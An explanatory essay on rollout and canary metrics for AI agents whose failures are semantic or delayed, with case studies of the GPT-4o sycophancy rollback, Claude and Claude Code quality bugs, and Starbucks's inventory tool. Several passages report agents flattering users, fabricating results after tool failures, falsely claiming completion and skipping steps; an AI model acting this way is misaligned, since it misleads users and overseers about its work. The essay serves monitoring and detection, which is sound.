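# Choosing rollout success metrics for AI agents whose failures are semantic or delayed

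## What canary analysis measures and what it cannot see in an agent

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on site reliability engineering (SRE, the running of large services), defines a canary release as putting a change into part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result. A team gives the new version a small share of live traffic, compares its results with those of the old version, and then extends the new version to everyone or withdraws it.

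In canary analysis, the canary is the small share of live traffic that the new version receives while the team judges it, and the control is the traffic that the old version still serves. Promotion gives the new version more traffic, and rollback sends traffic back to the old version. For AI agents, promotion and rollback also apply to permissions. A team promotes an agent by letting it act without approval and rolls it back by restoring the approval step.

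Canary releases are useful in ordinary software. Google traces most of its incidents to new programs or settings, and no test environment reproduces live traffic exactly. Waze, the navigation company, estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

A canary limits the failures a bad release can cause. Suppose a new version fails 20% of requests. If everyone gets it at once, one request in five fails until somebody repairs it. If it gets 5% of traffic, it adds only 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%, to the overall error rate. The canary therefore uses a twentieth of the error budget that a full release would use in the same time, where the error budget is the amount of failure a service may accumulate before it misses its reliability target. But the fault is also harder to notice, because a 1% rise on a graph of the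 whole service could have many causes. Google therefore advises teams to plot each version separately, so they can compare the new version's 20% error rate with the old version's near-zero rate.

Google calls this a very simple model. It assumes an even load and counts only unavailability, and a footnote excludes damage from incidents such as data leaks. That exclusion matters for software that moves money, because a rollback can protect later customers but does not recover what earlier ones lost.

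In a hypothetical example, a retailer's support agent handles 20,000 refund cases a week. The old version gets 2% of cases wrong and the new one 4%, and one wrong case in ten is severe. The new version receives 5% of the traffic, or 1,000 cases a week, and gets 40 wrong where the old version would have gotten 20 wrong. The old version serves as the control and gets 380 of the other 19,000 wrong, so the overall rate of wrong cases rises from 2% to 2.1%. Full promotion would raise the weekly total from 400 to 800, and the severe cases from 40 to 80. Both versions return the same error codes and respond equally fast, so a canary that compares only error codes and response times would not detect the difference.

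### One evaluation, step by step

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system Google then used to judge hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A rollout tool installs the new version on part of a service, then sends the analysis service a description of the canary machines, the control machines and the period to compare. For each metric, the analysis service fetches a series of measurements from each group and compares them with a statistical test that returns PASS or FAIL. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails. The rollout tool receives the overall PASS or FAIL result and continues, reverts or alerts a person. In practice, the analysis needs at least five minutes of data.

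The service tests only whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the old version, not whether either version is healthy. It would therefore not flag the 2% of refunds that the retailer's old version gets wrong, even if the retailer had a perfect measure of correctness. The service also learns what is normal for each program from past verdicts, and Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if a team keeps retrying a bad release, the service will eventually treat the bad behavior as normal.

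Google and Netflix later released Kayenta, a public tool of the same kind. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that the tool compares the canary with a freshly started copy of the old version, called the baseline, because servers that have been running for weeks behave differently from ones that have just started. It tests every metric separately and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, using weights the team has set. A successful score promotes the canary, a marginal one can go to a person for approval, and a failing one triggers a rollback.

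Flagger, an open-source program that automates releases on Kubernetes (a system for running server software), shifts traffic in smaller steps. In the example in its *Deployment Strategies*, it adds 2% of traffic to the canary every minute and checks the metrics each time. Each failed check pauses the increase, and after ten failures Flagger returns all traffic to the old version. If the checks pass, the canary reaches 50% of traffic after 25 minutes and Flagger promotes it.

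That schedule suits a website with thousands of requests a minute. The retailer's 20,000 cases a week come to about two a minute if they arrive evenly, so roughly 50 would arrive in those 25 minutes, and the new version would handle about 13 of them. At a 4% failure rate, it would make an average of about 0.5 wrong refunds before reaching full traffic.

### How teams choose the metrics

Google says a canary metric should indicate problems that users would notice. It should be representative, so that a few odd machines or a quiet hour do not decide the result. Any change in it should also be attributable to the release. The processor load of a whole machine is a poor choice because other programs on the machine affect it. Every added metric needs its own definition of acceptable behavior, and a bad definition either blocks good releases or lets bad ones through. Google therefore recommends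 ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems users can perceive and keeping the top few, "perhaps no more than a dozen". Davidovič and Beyer similarly found in practice that good health metrics were "surprisingly rare" and that adding weakly relevant ones made the verdicts worse.

Google then applies these tests to an example service that returns simple data such as product prices. The candidate metrics are processor use, memory, HTTP return codes (which show whether a request succeeded or failed), latency (response time) and correctness. Google chooses return codes and latency because, it argues, when either gets worse, that corresponds most closely to problems for users. It doesn't discuss correctness further. This is reasonable for a price lookup, because tests before the release can check whether the price is right, and most of the problems left to find in live traffic are crashes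 and slowness.

The tools start with similar metrics. Flagger's *Metrics Analysis* documents two built-in checks: the share of requests that do not end in a server error, and the response time within which 99% of requests finish. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, written for the release system that Kayenta fits into, recommends latency, errors and saturation (how close a service is to its capacity).

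| Tool | Starting metrics | Condition for passing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary Analysis Service (Davidovič and Beyer) | Crash rate, share of failed calls between programs | No check significantly worse than the control | At least 5 minutes of data |
| Kayenta in Spinnaker | Latency, errors, saturation | No run below 75, last run at 95 or more | 3 hours, in three runs |
| Flagger | Request success rate, request duration | At least 99% success; 99% of requests within 500 ms | 25 minutes in the example above |

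These are examples and starting values, and the tools accept others. Flagger will act on any query that returns a number, so the retailer could supply "share of refunds that were correct" once it could compute that figure while the canary was running. In Spinnaker, it would also have to group the metric carefully, because a group can pass even when one of its metrics fails. The documentation advises giving a vital metric its own group or marking it as critical. If a critical metric fails, the entire canary's score is set to zero.

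### What an agent is, and how it fails

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it through tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) lists the usual tools as file systems, databases, command shells and APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another). The retailer's agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the refund policy, instructs the payments service and writes a reply.

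A semantic failure is a well-formed output or action that raises no technical error but is wrong for the task. For example, a customer returns one of two shirts, and the agent refunds both. A delayed failure, which may also be semantic, is one whose harm appears only after the canary would normally have ended. For example, the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way but sends it to the wrong account, and the customer notices three weeks later on a bank statement.

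An outcome metric measures the result that matters, such as the share of refunds with the right amount and the right recipient. A proxy metric stands in for the outcome because it is available sooner or is easier to collect. The retailer uses one when it counts customers who do not write again within a day. Conventional services also use proxies. In an example published by USENIX, an association for computing systems professionals, the share of recommendations that people click on stands in for whether the recommendations are right. A sudden drop can mean that the suggestions are irrelevant, but a sudden rise can also signal a fault, such as an item offered at a ruinously low price. The retailer's count is likely to be ambiguous in the same way, because customers whom the agent overpays seldom write back to object.

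*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how far a proxy can differ from the outcome. Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 programming tasks that required fixing a known bug. The proxy was whether the agent submitted a patch (a proposed code change), and the outcome was whether the patch passed the project's tests. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and solved the task in 44% of them. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches failed, which Mehta calls silent semantic failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch in only 70% of runs but solved the task in 50%.

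The exact percentages should not carry much weight, because the sample is only fifty tasks and these models are no longer the newest. The reversed ranking is more instructive. A team that moved from GPT-5 to Gemini on these tasks and judged the rollout by completion rate would have seen it fall from 100% to 70% and rolled back the version that fixed more bugs.

### Where the assumptions break

Return codes work as a canary metric when a failed task usually produces a failed request. In the retailer's case, the payments service receives a valid order number and a valid amount, pays that amount and returns code 200, which means success. The agent chose the wrong amount, but the payments service can't detect this because it has no record of how many shirts were returned.

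The agent's own tools can mislead it in the same way. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent variations of one query to a commercial API that searches for people by seniority and employer size. The API reported 28,417 matches when the size range was written as "51,200" and 160,884 when it was written as "51-200". It also reported 160,884 when they left out the size filter, which suggests that the server had discarded the hyphenated version. Every response had status code 200 and no error field. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies faults that can't be detected by inspecting the response alone, because the response is well formed and internally consistent.

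Monitoring may miss even a fault that produces an explicit error, because the agent can replace the error with fluent text. In controlled trials with failing tools, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that 6–26% of the faulted runs ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a live case from a personal-assistant system he built and runs. A logging bug saved an HTTP error page in place of news items, and the language model turned it into an industry analysis of a "platform crisis" that had not happened. The user received the analysis as a routine digest, and every automated check passed.

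Response time is no better a guide. A wrong refund takes about as long as a right one, and Mehta found a weak negative correlation (−0.26) between silent failures and run length. A canary that skips a necessary step would look faster.

Google's guidance on canary timing makes delayed failures hard to measure. It requires the interval over which a metric is computed to be no longer than the canary itself. An errors-per-hour metric, for example, can fail a sound version in a 30-minute canary because it includes errors from before the release. For a harm that takes three weeks to surface, the natural metric is complaints within 21 days of the case, which a one-week canary is too short to measure. Extending the canary to three weeks would delay releases. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, so a team that changes its agent every week would have two finished versions waiting while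 it judged a third. Correcting for late reports can recover some of the missing information.

The other rule is that a canary must last at least as long as one unit of work. In a web service the unit is a request, which takes seconds. For the retailer, the unit's length depends on when a refund case ends. The definition that matches the harm ends the case when the customer has the right money and no longer has reason to dispute it. That takes weeks, so every default in the table above is too short. Any canary would be long enough if the case ended when the agent sent its reply, which takes minutes.

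Wu documented 22 incidents in eight weeks that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Even the shortest delay was more than four times as long as the three-hour canary Spinnaker suggests. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. Wu was describing his own system and included only incidents with a silent phase, so his figures show how long such failures can last in one heavily tested system (it had 4,286 unit tests), but not how common they are.

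Delay also makes it harder to attribute a complaint to the right version. If the new version misinforms a customer on Monday, the customer may write again on Thursday and reach the old version, which then appears to have caused the complaint. Flagger can keep a visitor on one version with a browser cookie, but the cookie lasts a day by default, and Flagger clears it when the canary ends. To trace a complaint that arrives after three weeks, the retailer has to store the version number with each case.

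The standard guidance already recognizes these limits. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* counts a success code with the wrong content as an error, and adds that only end-to-end tests of the system can detect it. Google's *Service Level Objectives* says that every kind of system should care about correctness, but that ensuring it is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility, since correctness tends to depend more on the data than on the infrastructure. That division of labor made sense when another team had tested the logic before release. With an agent, part of the logic is a model's judgment on each new case, and releases have passed their checks and then failed in use.

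Recent advice for language-model applications only partly addresses semantic and delayed failures. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends an offline test suite before release, then a 24–48 hour canary on 5–10% of traffic, during which the team monitors latency, error rates and user feedback. In a 48-hour canary on 5% of traffic, the retailer's new version would handle about 290 cases and get 11 or 12 wrong. User feedback might reveal a few of those errors, mostly through customers who received too little.

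The closest thing to guidance for this situation is Google's short passage on non-interactive systems, such as video encoding, where the work takes longer than a request and a finished job can still be done badly. For these systems, the team may need to measure the quality of the processing itself, which is "completely application-specific". The retailer would have to decide what counts as a correct refund and find a record that shows whether the customer got one.

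## Releases that passed their checks and failed in use

Between April 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Starbucks reversed or repaired AI products that had done well on the companies' own measures but later showed faults in use. Accounts from the companies and the press show what each company measured, what it missed and how long the fault lasted.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how the update passed review.

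The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) on math, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, which mostly concerned malicious users, and had experts spend time talking with the model. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared it with the old one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Such a test resembles a canary release that measures users' reactions instead of error codes.

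The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these subjective doubts against the favorable numbers and launched the model.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. Developers had used thumbs ratings to help train the update and then to help judge it, and a metric tends to become less reliable once developers optimize for it. Ratings are also a poor test for sycophancy because people often like being agreed with. The retailer would have the same problem with satisfaction scores from customers it overpays.

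OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model) that night and began a full rollback on Monday, four days after the rollout started. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination (the model stating invented facts), deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing ...". Previously, it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly. Without a threshold, a team could have the same argument at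 its next launch about whether a few testers' concerns outweigh a good A/B result.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's trouble that summer came from the systems that run its Claude models, and no new model was involved. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs:

- **Routing.** From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the answers. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its load, on August 29, raised the share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
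- **Stray characters.** From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- **Word selection.** A change to the code that picks each next word exposed an older compiler bug, which sometimes removed the likeliest word from consideration. Anthropic dates this release to August 25 in one place and August 26 in another.

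Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Its engineers also make spot checks and deploy to small canary groups first. The evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so an answer can go wrong in the middle and still end up correct. The evaluations were also noisy, which made a small decline hard to tell from chance.

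With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a 1,000-question evaluation sent through the same routing would have lost about eight correct answers if every misrouted request had produced a wrong one. It would have lost fewer if Claude recovered from some of the mistakes, and none if it ran on servers the bug didn't affect. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults like this one.

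The damage also fell unevenly across users, which an average over all requests did not show. The routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted, although no more than 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in any hour.

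Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the bad answers. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports did not point to a single cause.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August as the reports became more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the jump to the load change made that day. Anthropic fixed the stray-character bug on September 2, after 8 days, and started to reverse the word-selection change on September 4, after 9 or 10 days. It also deployed the routing fix on September 4, 30 days after the bug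 appeared, and finished installing it everywhere on September 18.

The routing bug also shows that canaries are limited in general, because they compare two versions under the conditions at the time, and later changes to the surrounding system can make a small fault much larger. A canary run on August 5 could have shown the fault only at its initial rate. Twenty-four days later, a different change that looked routine increased that rate twentyfold.

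### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands, so its failures are closer to those of the retailer's agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal evaluations, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on the default, and it reversed the change on April 7. A canary that compared response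 times would have shown an improvement.

The second change, on March 26, was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning from it once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn instead. The agent kept editing files and calling tools, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools.

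This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so shorter tests could not trigger it. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10, after 15 days.

The bug repeatedly made the system process text that it would normally have kept in a cache (a temporary store). Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Comparing the amount of processing per session, a conventional measurement, could have revealed the bug without anyone having to judge the quality of the code, if the comparison covered only sessions resumed after an hour. The increase might have been too small to notice across all sessions.

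The third change, on April 16, added a system-prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

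The retailer's new version lowers the share of correct refunds from 98% to 96%, a drop of about 2%. A test suite that misses a 3% drop could easily miss this one, even though the retailer's severe errors would double.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes this partly to employees using different builds from the public's. The company's early communications were another obstacle. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that they implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The last repair came 47 days after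 the first change.

Some users had meanwhile made their own measurements. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first toward editing immediately. According to InfoQ, the symptoms she reported fit the causes that Anthropic later found, though the postmortem does not confirm all her claims. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Nolan repeats the figure without describing the tasks or the scoring, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%.

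Anthropic now promises broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and says more of its staff will use the exact public build. For any change that could reduce intelligence, it also promises gradual rollouts and soak periods, which are fixed waits at one stage of a rollout so that delayed problems have time to appear. The effect of these added safeguards depends largely on who decides which changes qualify. Anthropic introduced the reasoning bug in a change meant to improve efficiency, and a team could plausibly have exempted that change from a rule meant for changes to the model's behavior.

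### Starbucks's stock-counting tool, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, Starbucks announced Automated Counting, a tool to replace hand counts of milk, syrup and other drink ingredients in its North American stores. Rogelberg (2026) calls it an agent in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, but it was an image-recognition system and did not much resemble the retailer's agent. The tool scanned shelves with tablet cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, according to The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*. Its errors were still semantic failures, because a wrong count is a valid number.

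At the launch, Starbucks's technology chief said stores using the tool were counting stock "eight times more frequently", Restaurant Dive reported. The vendor, NomadGo, advertised counts up to eight times faster than manual ones, with 99% accuracy. Only the accuracy figure shows whether counts are right, but NomadGo reached 99% in controlled tests, according to GeekWire, which drew on a Fast Company investigation.

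Conditions were harder in the 11,300 stores, where reflections in refrigerator doors doubled milk counts and weak Wi-Fi erased counts halfway through. New packaging could require up to six weeks of retraining, and NomadGo's developers sometimes learned of it only when it reached the shelves. A shift supervisor told Rogelberg that the tool "got less accurate over time". Even a careful trial in a few stores would have overestimated the tool's accuracy if it had ended before the holiday cups arrived.

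The harm was also delayed. If the tool overcounted an item, the store did not receive enough of it in the next delivery. By then the shortage could have many explanations, because Starbucks was already struggling with unreliable suppliers and old ordering systems.

Store workers revealed the fault. In *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, published by Reuters on January 27, 2026, Cunningham reported that ten workers and managers had described frequent miscounts. A video uploaded by Starbucks showed the app missing a bottle of peppermint syrup. Starbucks responded that the app had improved product availability. That would have been a good outcome metric, but Starbucks gave no figure for it. The company told NomadGo on April 3 that it was ending the project and told its staff on May 18, about nine months after the launch.

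The reason for the withdrawal is less certain than the miscounts. Starbucks said it had listened to feedback when the tool "fell short". Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*, quotes NomadGo's chief executive, who called the decision a complete surprise and blamed a change of leadership and strategy. People who had worked on the tool also blamed Starbucks's 1990s stock system. Neither company has published an error rate from the stores that would help settle the matter.

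### How common such rollbacks are

A survey gives a much broader but less reliable count. Sinch (2026), which sells communications services to businesses, reported that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a live customer-communications agent because of a governance failure. The survey covered 2,527 senior decision makers at large firms in ten countries, of whom 31% said they had rolled back an agent over the exposure of personal data, 22% over hallucination and 16% over a lack of auditability. A lack of auditability means that a firm could not adequately trace what its agent had done, which is a different problem from a wrong answer.

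Sinch commissioned the survey, as ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* points out, and has an interest in the result because it sells communications infrastructure. Its report, *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), concludes that the underlying problem is inadequate communications infrastructure. The main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between respondents' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in their AI deployment. Both are opinions from the same people, and the correlation was the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables.

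The answers are self-reported and vary by role and region. Among technical leaders, 77% reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. The rate was 63% in North America and 90% in France. Sinch also describes the 74% in two conflicting ways, as a share of all enterprises and as a share of those that had deployed an agent. If it covers all enterprises, many must have withdrawn their agents entirely, because only 62% of respondents had one live.

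Of the firms that called their own guardrails fully mature, 81% reported a rollback, which is above average. According to IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*, Sinch suspects that these firms detect more of their failures. A modest difference in detection could explain the gap. If nine in ten firms had a fault serious enough to justify a rollback, firms that noticed 90% of these faults would report a rate of 81%, and firms that noticed 82% would report 74%. But some firms may have built strong guardrails because an earlier agent had failed, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a low rollback rate is poor evidence that a firm's releases are good.

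### What the cases have in common

In all four cases, users helped expose the fault. Even the evaluation that caught the brevity instruction was part of an investigation that user complaints had prompted. The companies also had warnings before they acted. OpenAI's testers were uneasy, and Starbucks had warnings from its store workers. Anthropic had evaluations showing that lower effort reduced quality, as well as early complaints in both years. Better metrics would have made some of these warnings clearer, but a team also needs to decide in advance which warnings can stop a release, for example by making a poor result on one measure enough to block it.

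Some faults were harder to find than others. The sycophantic GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users within two days, and they could see its behavior in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's bugs affected only some users, and Starbucks's tool got worse as the products on the shelves changed. The lower reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic knew about the loss but underestimated how much users would mind.

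There is little evidence about agents. The GPT-4o and Claude cases of 2025 mainly concern chat models, whose users read the answers as they arrive. Claude Code is the only language-model agent of the four, and many of its users are programmers who can inspect its work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ observed that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can stay hidden in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. The retailer's agent is more like an automated pipeline than a chat model. In the four days that OpenAI took to begin its rollback, the retailer's canary would handle about 570 cases and get 23 wrong, compared with 11 for the old version. Overpaid customers would seldom complain, so the retailer can't count on its users to find the fault as quickly as ChatGPT's users did.

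Published cases are also a selected sample. A company has little reason to write a post-mortem when a canary quietly stops a bad release, and it can't write one about a fault that nobody has found. So the four cases can't show how often canaries work, and they probably make detection look faster than it is, because the slowest failures may still be undiscovered. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the main accounts of their own failures, and outsiders can check only parts of those accounts.

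The table counts from the first release of each fault to the first rollback or fix.

| Case | What changed | What the measures showed | What revealed the fault | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Combined training changes, including a reward for thumbs ratings | Good offline results and A/B test; some testers uneasy | Early usage and user feedback | 4 days |
| Claude, 2025: routing | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Evaluations did not capture the decline | User reports | 30 days |
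| Claude, 2025: stray characters | Wrong server setting | Evaluations did not capture the decline | User reports and the investigation they prompted | 8 days |
| Claude, 2025: word selection | New code exposed a compiler bug | Evaluations did not capture the decline | User reports and the investigation they prompted | 9 or 10 days |
| Claude Code, 2026: effort | Default lowered from high to medium | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | User complaints | 34 days |
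| Claude Code, 2026: lost reasoning | Earlier reasoning cleared on every turn | Passed code reviews, tests and staff use | User complaints | 15 days |
| Claude Code, 2026: brevity | Word limits in the system prompt | No regressions in weeks of testing | Broader evaluation during the investigation | 4 days |
| Starbucks, 2025–26 | Camera counts replaced hand counts | 99% accuracy in controlled tests; more frequent counts | Store workers | About 9 months |

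## Listing the failures and defining task success

OpenAI's release process for its GPT-4o update had no sycophancy score, so OpenAI could not have blocked the update over a poor one. A team is more likely to find gaps like this if it lists the ways its agent can fail before it chooses metrics.

The retailer's refund agent is an example with invented figures and rules. Its new version gets 40 of its 1,000 weekly cases wrong, twice as many as the old version would. Customers have 30 days after delivery to return goods. The warehouse scans each returned parcel, and the agent refunds the price of the scanned items to the card used to buy them. A staff member must approve any refund above $200. The agent may also refuse a request or hand the case to a person.

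### Writing the failure list

Each row of the list describes one failure in words that a customer or an accountant would recognize, such as "pays for an item the customer kept". "Hallucination" is too vague because the team wouldn't know where to look. Before choosing a metric for each failure, the team records where evidence of it would first appear, who would see it, how long that usually takes, how severe the failure is and whether the retailer can reverse it.

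Teams can easily leave the observer and the delay out of a failure list. After studying the 22 silent incidents in his own system, Wu concluded that every report of such an incident should record how long it stayed silent and who noticed it. In a failure list, the team estimates both in advance. The estimates often show that a failure leaves a trace well before anyone sees it. If the agent refunds the wrong account, the payments ledger contains the wrong account number within seconds, but the customer notices three weeks later. A metric based on the ledger can eliminate most of that delay.

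The first rows come from complaints and bug reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends starting a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Complaints and bug reports include only failures that somebody has noticed, so a published list of failure types can help the team think of others. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven types that arose in large production systems. The right-hand column applies each one to the retailer.

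| Failure mode | Pandey's example | Possible failure in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | A system chose a near-duplicate client record, and every later step built on it | Chooses the wrong one of two similar orders |
| Incomplete tool data | A profile service timed out, and the system used old or default values | Repeats a refund because the payment history is out of date |
| Narrowing outputs | A recommender with healthy accuracy became repetitive | Offers store credit to nearly everyone |
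| Inconsistent entry points | The same access request got different decisions through the screen and the API | Refuses by email a return that it accepts in chat |
| Right decision, wrong explanation | A risk system's explanations blamed geography when behavior was the cause | Correctly refuses a return but cites a rule that does not exist |
| Shortcuts under load | A system with a strict time limit skipped data when busy | Skips the order lookup during a sale |
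| Drift toward a proxy | A ranking system gained clicks while retention fell | Closes cases quickly and leaves customers to write again |

The cascading error took several days to detect, the narrowing outputs took one to two weeks, and the drift toward a proxy took several weeks. According to Pandey, the usual metrics miss four of the seven failure modes entirely and detect the other three only partly or late.

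This is weak evidence about how often agents fail in these ways. Pandey, the sole author, gives no incident counts, and some of the examples come from recommendation or scoring systems that may not have used a language model. The experiments cover four of the seven modes and use synthetic data, and the paper lists "No production data" among its limitations. In one experiment, the share of incomplete tool responses rises from 4% to 58% while accuracy falls only from 87% to 84%. Pandey simulated both series, so the experiment illustrates how accuracy could stay stable despite a fault but can't establish that this happens with real faults.

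Two other studies draw on more cases. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) uses 397 failure records from the research literature and 1,196 episodes from GitHub. It cautions that differences between the two sources may reflect which failures each makes visible rather than how common those failures are. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools and rated nearly 60% of those failures high or critical. People have more reason to report a deleted database than a clumsy edit, so the true share of serious failures is probably lower. The severe incidents often involved unauthorized changes, misleading claims of completion or a failure to stop safely, and an agent that pays out money could fail in all of these ways.

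With these prompts, the retailer might write the following list.

| Failure | First mark | Who sees it | Usual delay | Severity | Reversible? | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for an item the customer kept | Ledger amount exceeds value of scanned items | Stock auditor | 1–3 months | Moderate | Rarely | Share of refunds that match the scanned items |
| Pays too little | Ledger amount is below value of scanned items | Customer | 3–10 days | Moderate | Yes | Share of refunds that match the scanned items |
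| Pays the wrong account | Account number in the ledger | Customer | 3 weeks | Severe | Rarely | Share of refunds sent to the card that paid |
| Claims to have paid but has not | Reply without a ledger entry | Customer | 1–2 weeks | Moderate | Yes | Share of claimed refunds found in the ledger |
| Refunds one return twice | Second ledger entry | Finance team | Up to a month | Moderate | Sometimes | Share of returns with more than one refund |
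| Refuses a valid return | Case closed as "refused" | Customer, who may give up | Days, or never | Moderate | If the customer persists | Share of refusals that the order record supports |
| Hands over a case with false facts | Hand-off note | Staff member who checks the note | Hours, or never | Moderate to severe | Sometimes | Share of notes that match the order record |
| Tells a customer a false rule | Wording of the reply | Customer whose later return fails | Weeks or months | Moderate | Partly | None |

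No metric covers the last row. Suppose the agent refunds a shirt correctly but wrongly adds that customers have 60 days to return goods. The other metrics compare only amounts, accounts and dates, which are all recorded correctly, so they miss the error. A new version could make this mistake ten times as often without changing any metric the retailer watches. A person or a model has to read the replies to detect it.

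The list will also lack failures that nobody has imagined. Wu checked his system's automated audit against 15 past incidents and found that the audit, as it stood before each incident, would not have fully caught any of them. Twelve of the incidents belonged to categories that the audit did not cover. The checks he added afterward would at least partly block 13 of the 15 if they recurred. The retailer should therefore add a row to the table after every new kind of failure, and should not assume that the table is complete.

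### Choosing the unit and the end state

The success rate depends on whether the retailer counts turns or cases. A turn is one message from the agent and the actions behind it. Suppose a case takes eight turns and the agent gets each turn right 99.5% of the time. If errors are independent and one bad turn spoils the case, 0.995⁸ = 96.1% of cases succeed. A dashboard that counted turns would show 99.5% for an agent that, like the retailer's new version, gets about 4% of its cases wrong.

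Counting conversations can overstate success. A customer who writes three times about one return can produce three conversations, and the agent may have closed the first two as solved. The retailer therefore counts each return as one case and attaches every later message about the return to that case.

Anthropic separates the transcript of a task from its outcome. An agent may end by telling a customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Agents sometimes claim results they never obtained, so the retailer should judge the case by the payments ledger rather than the agent's closing message.

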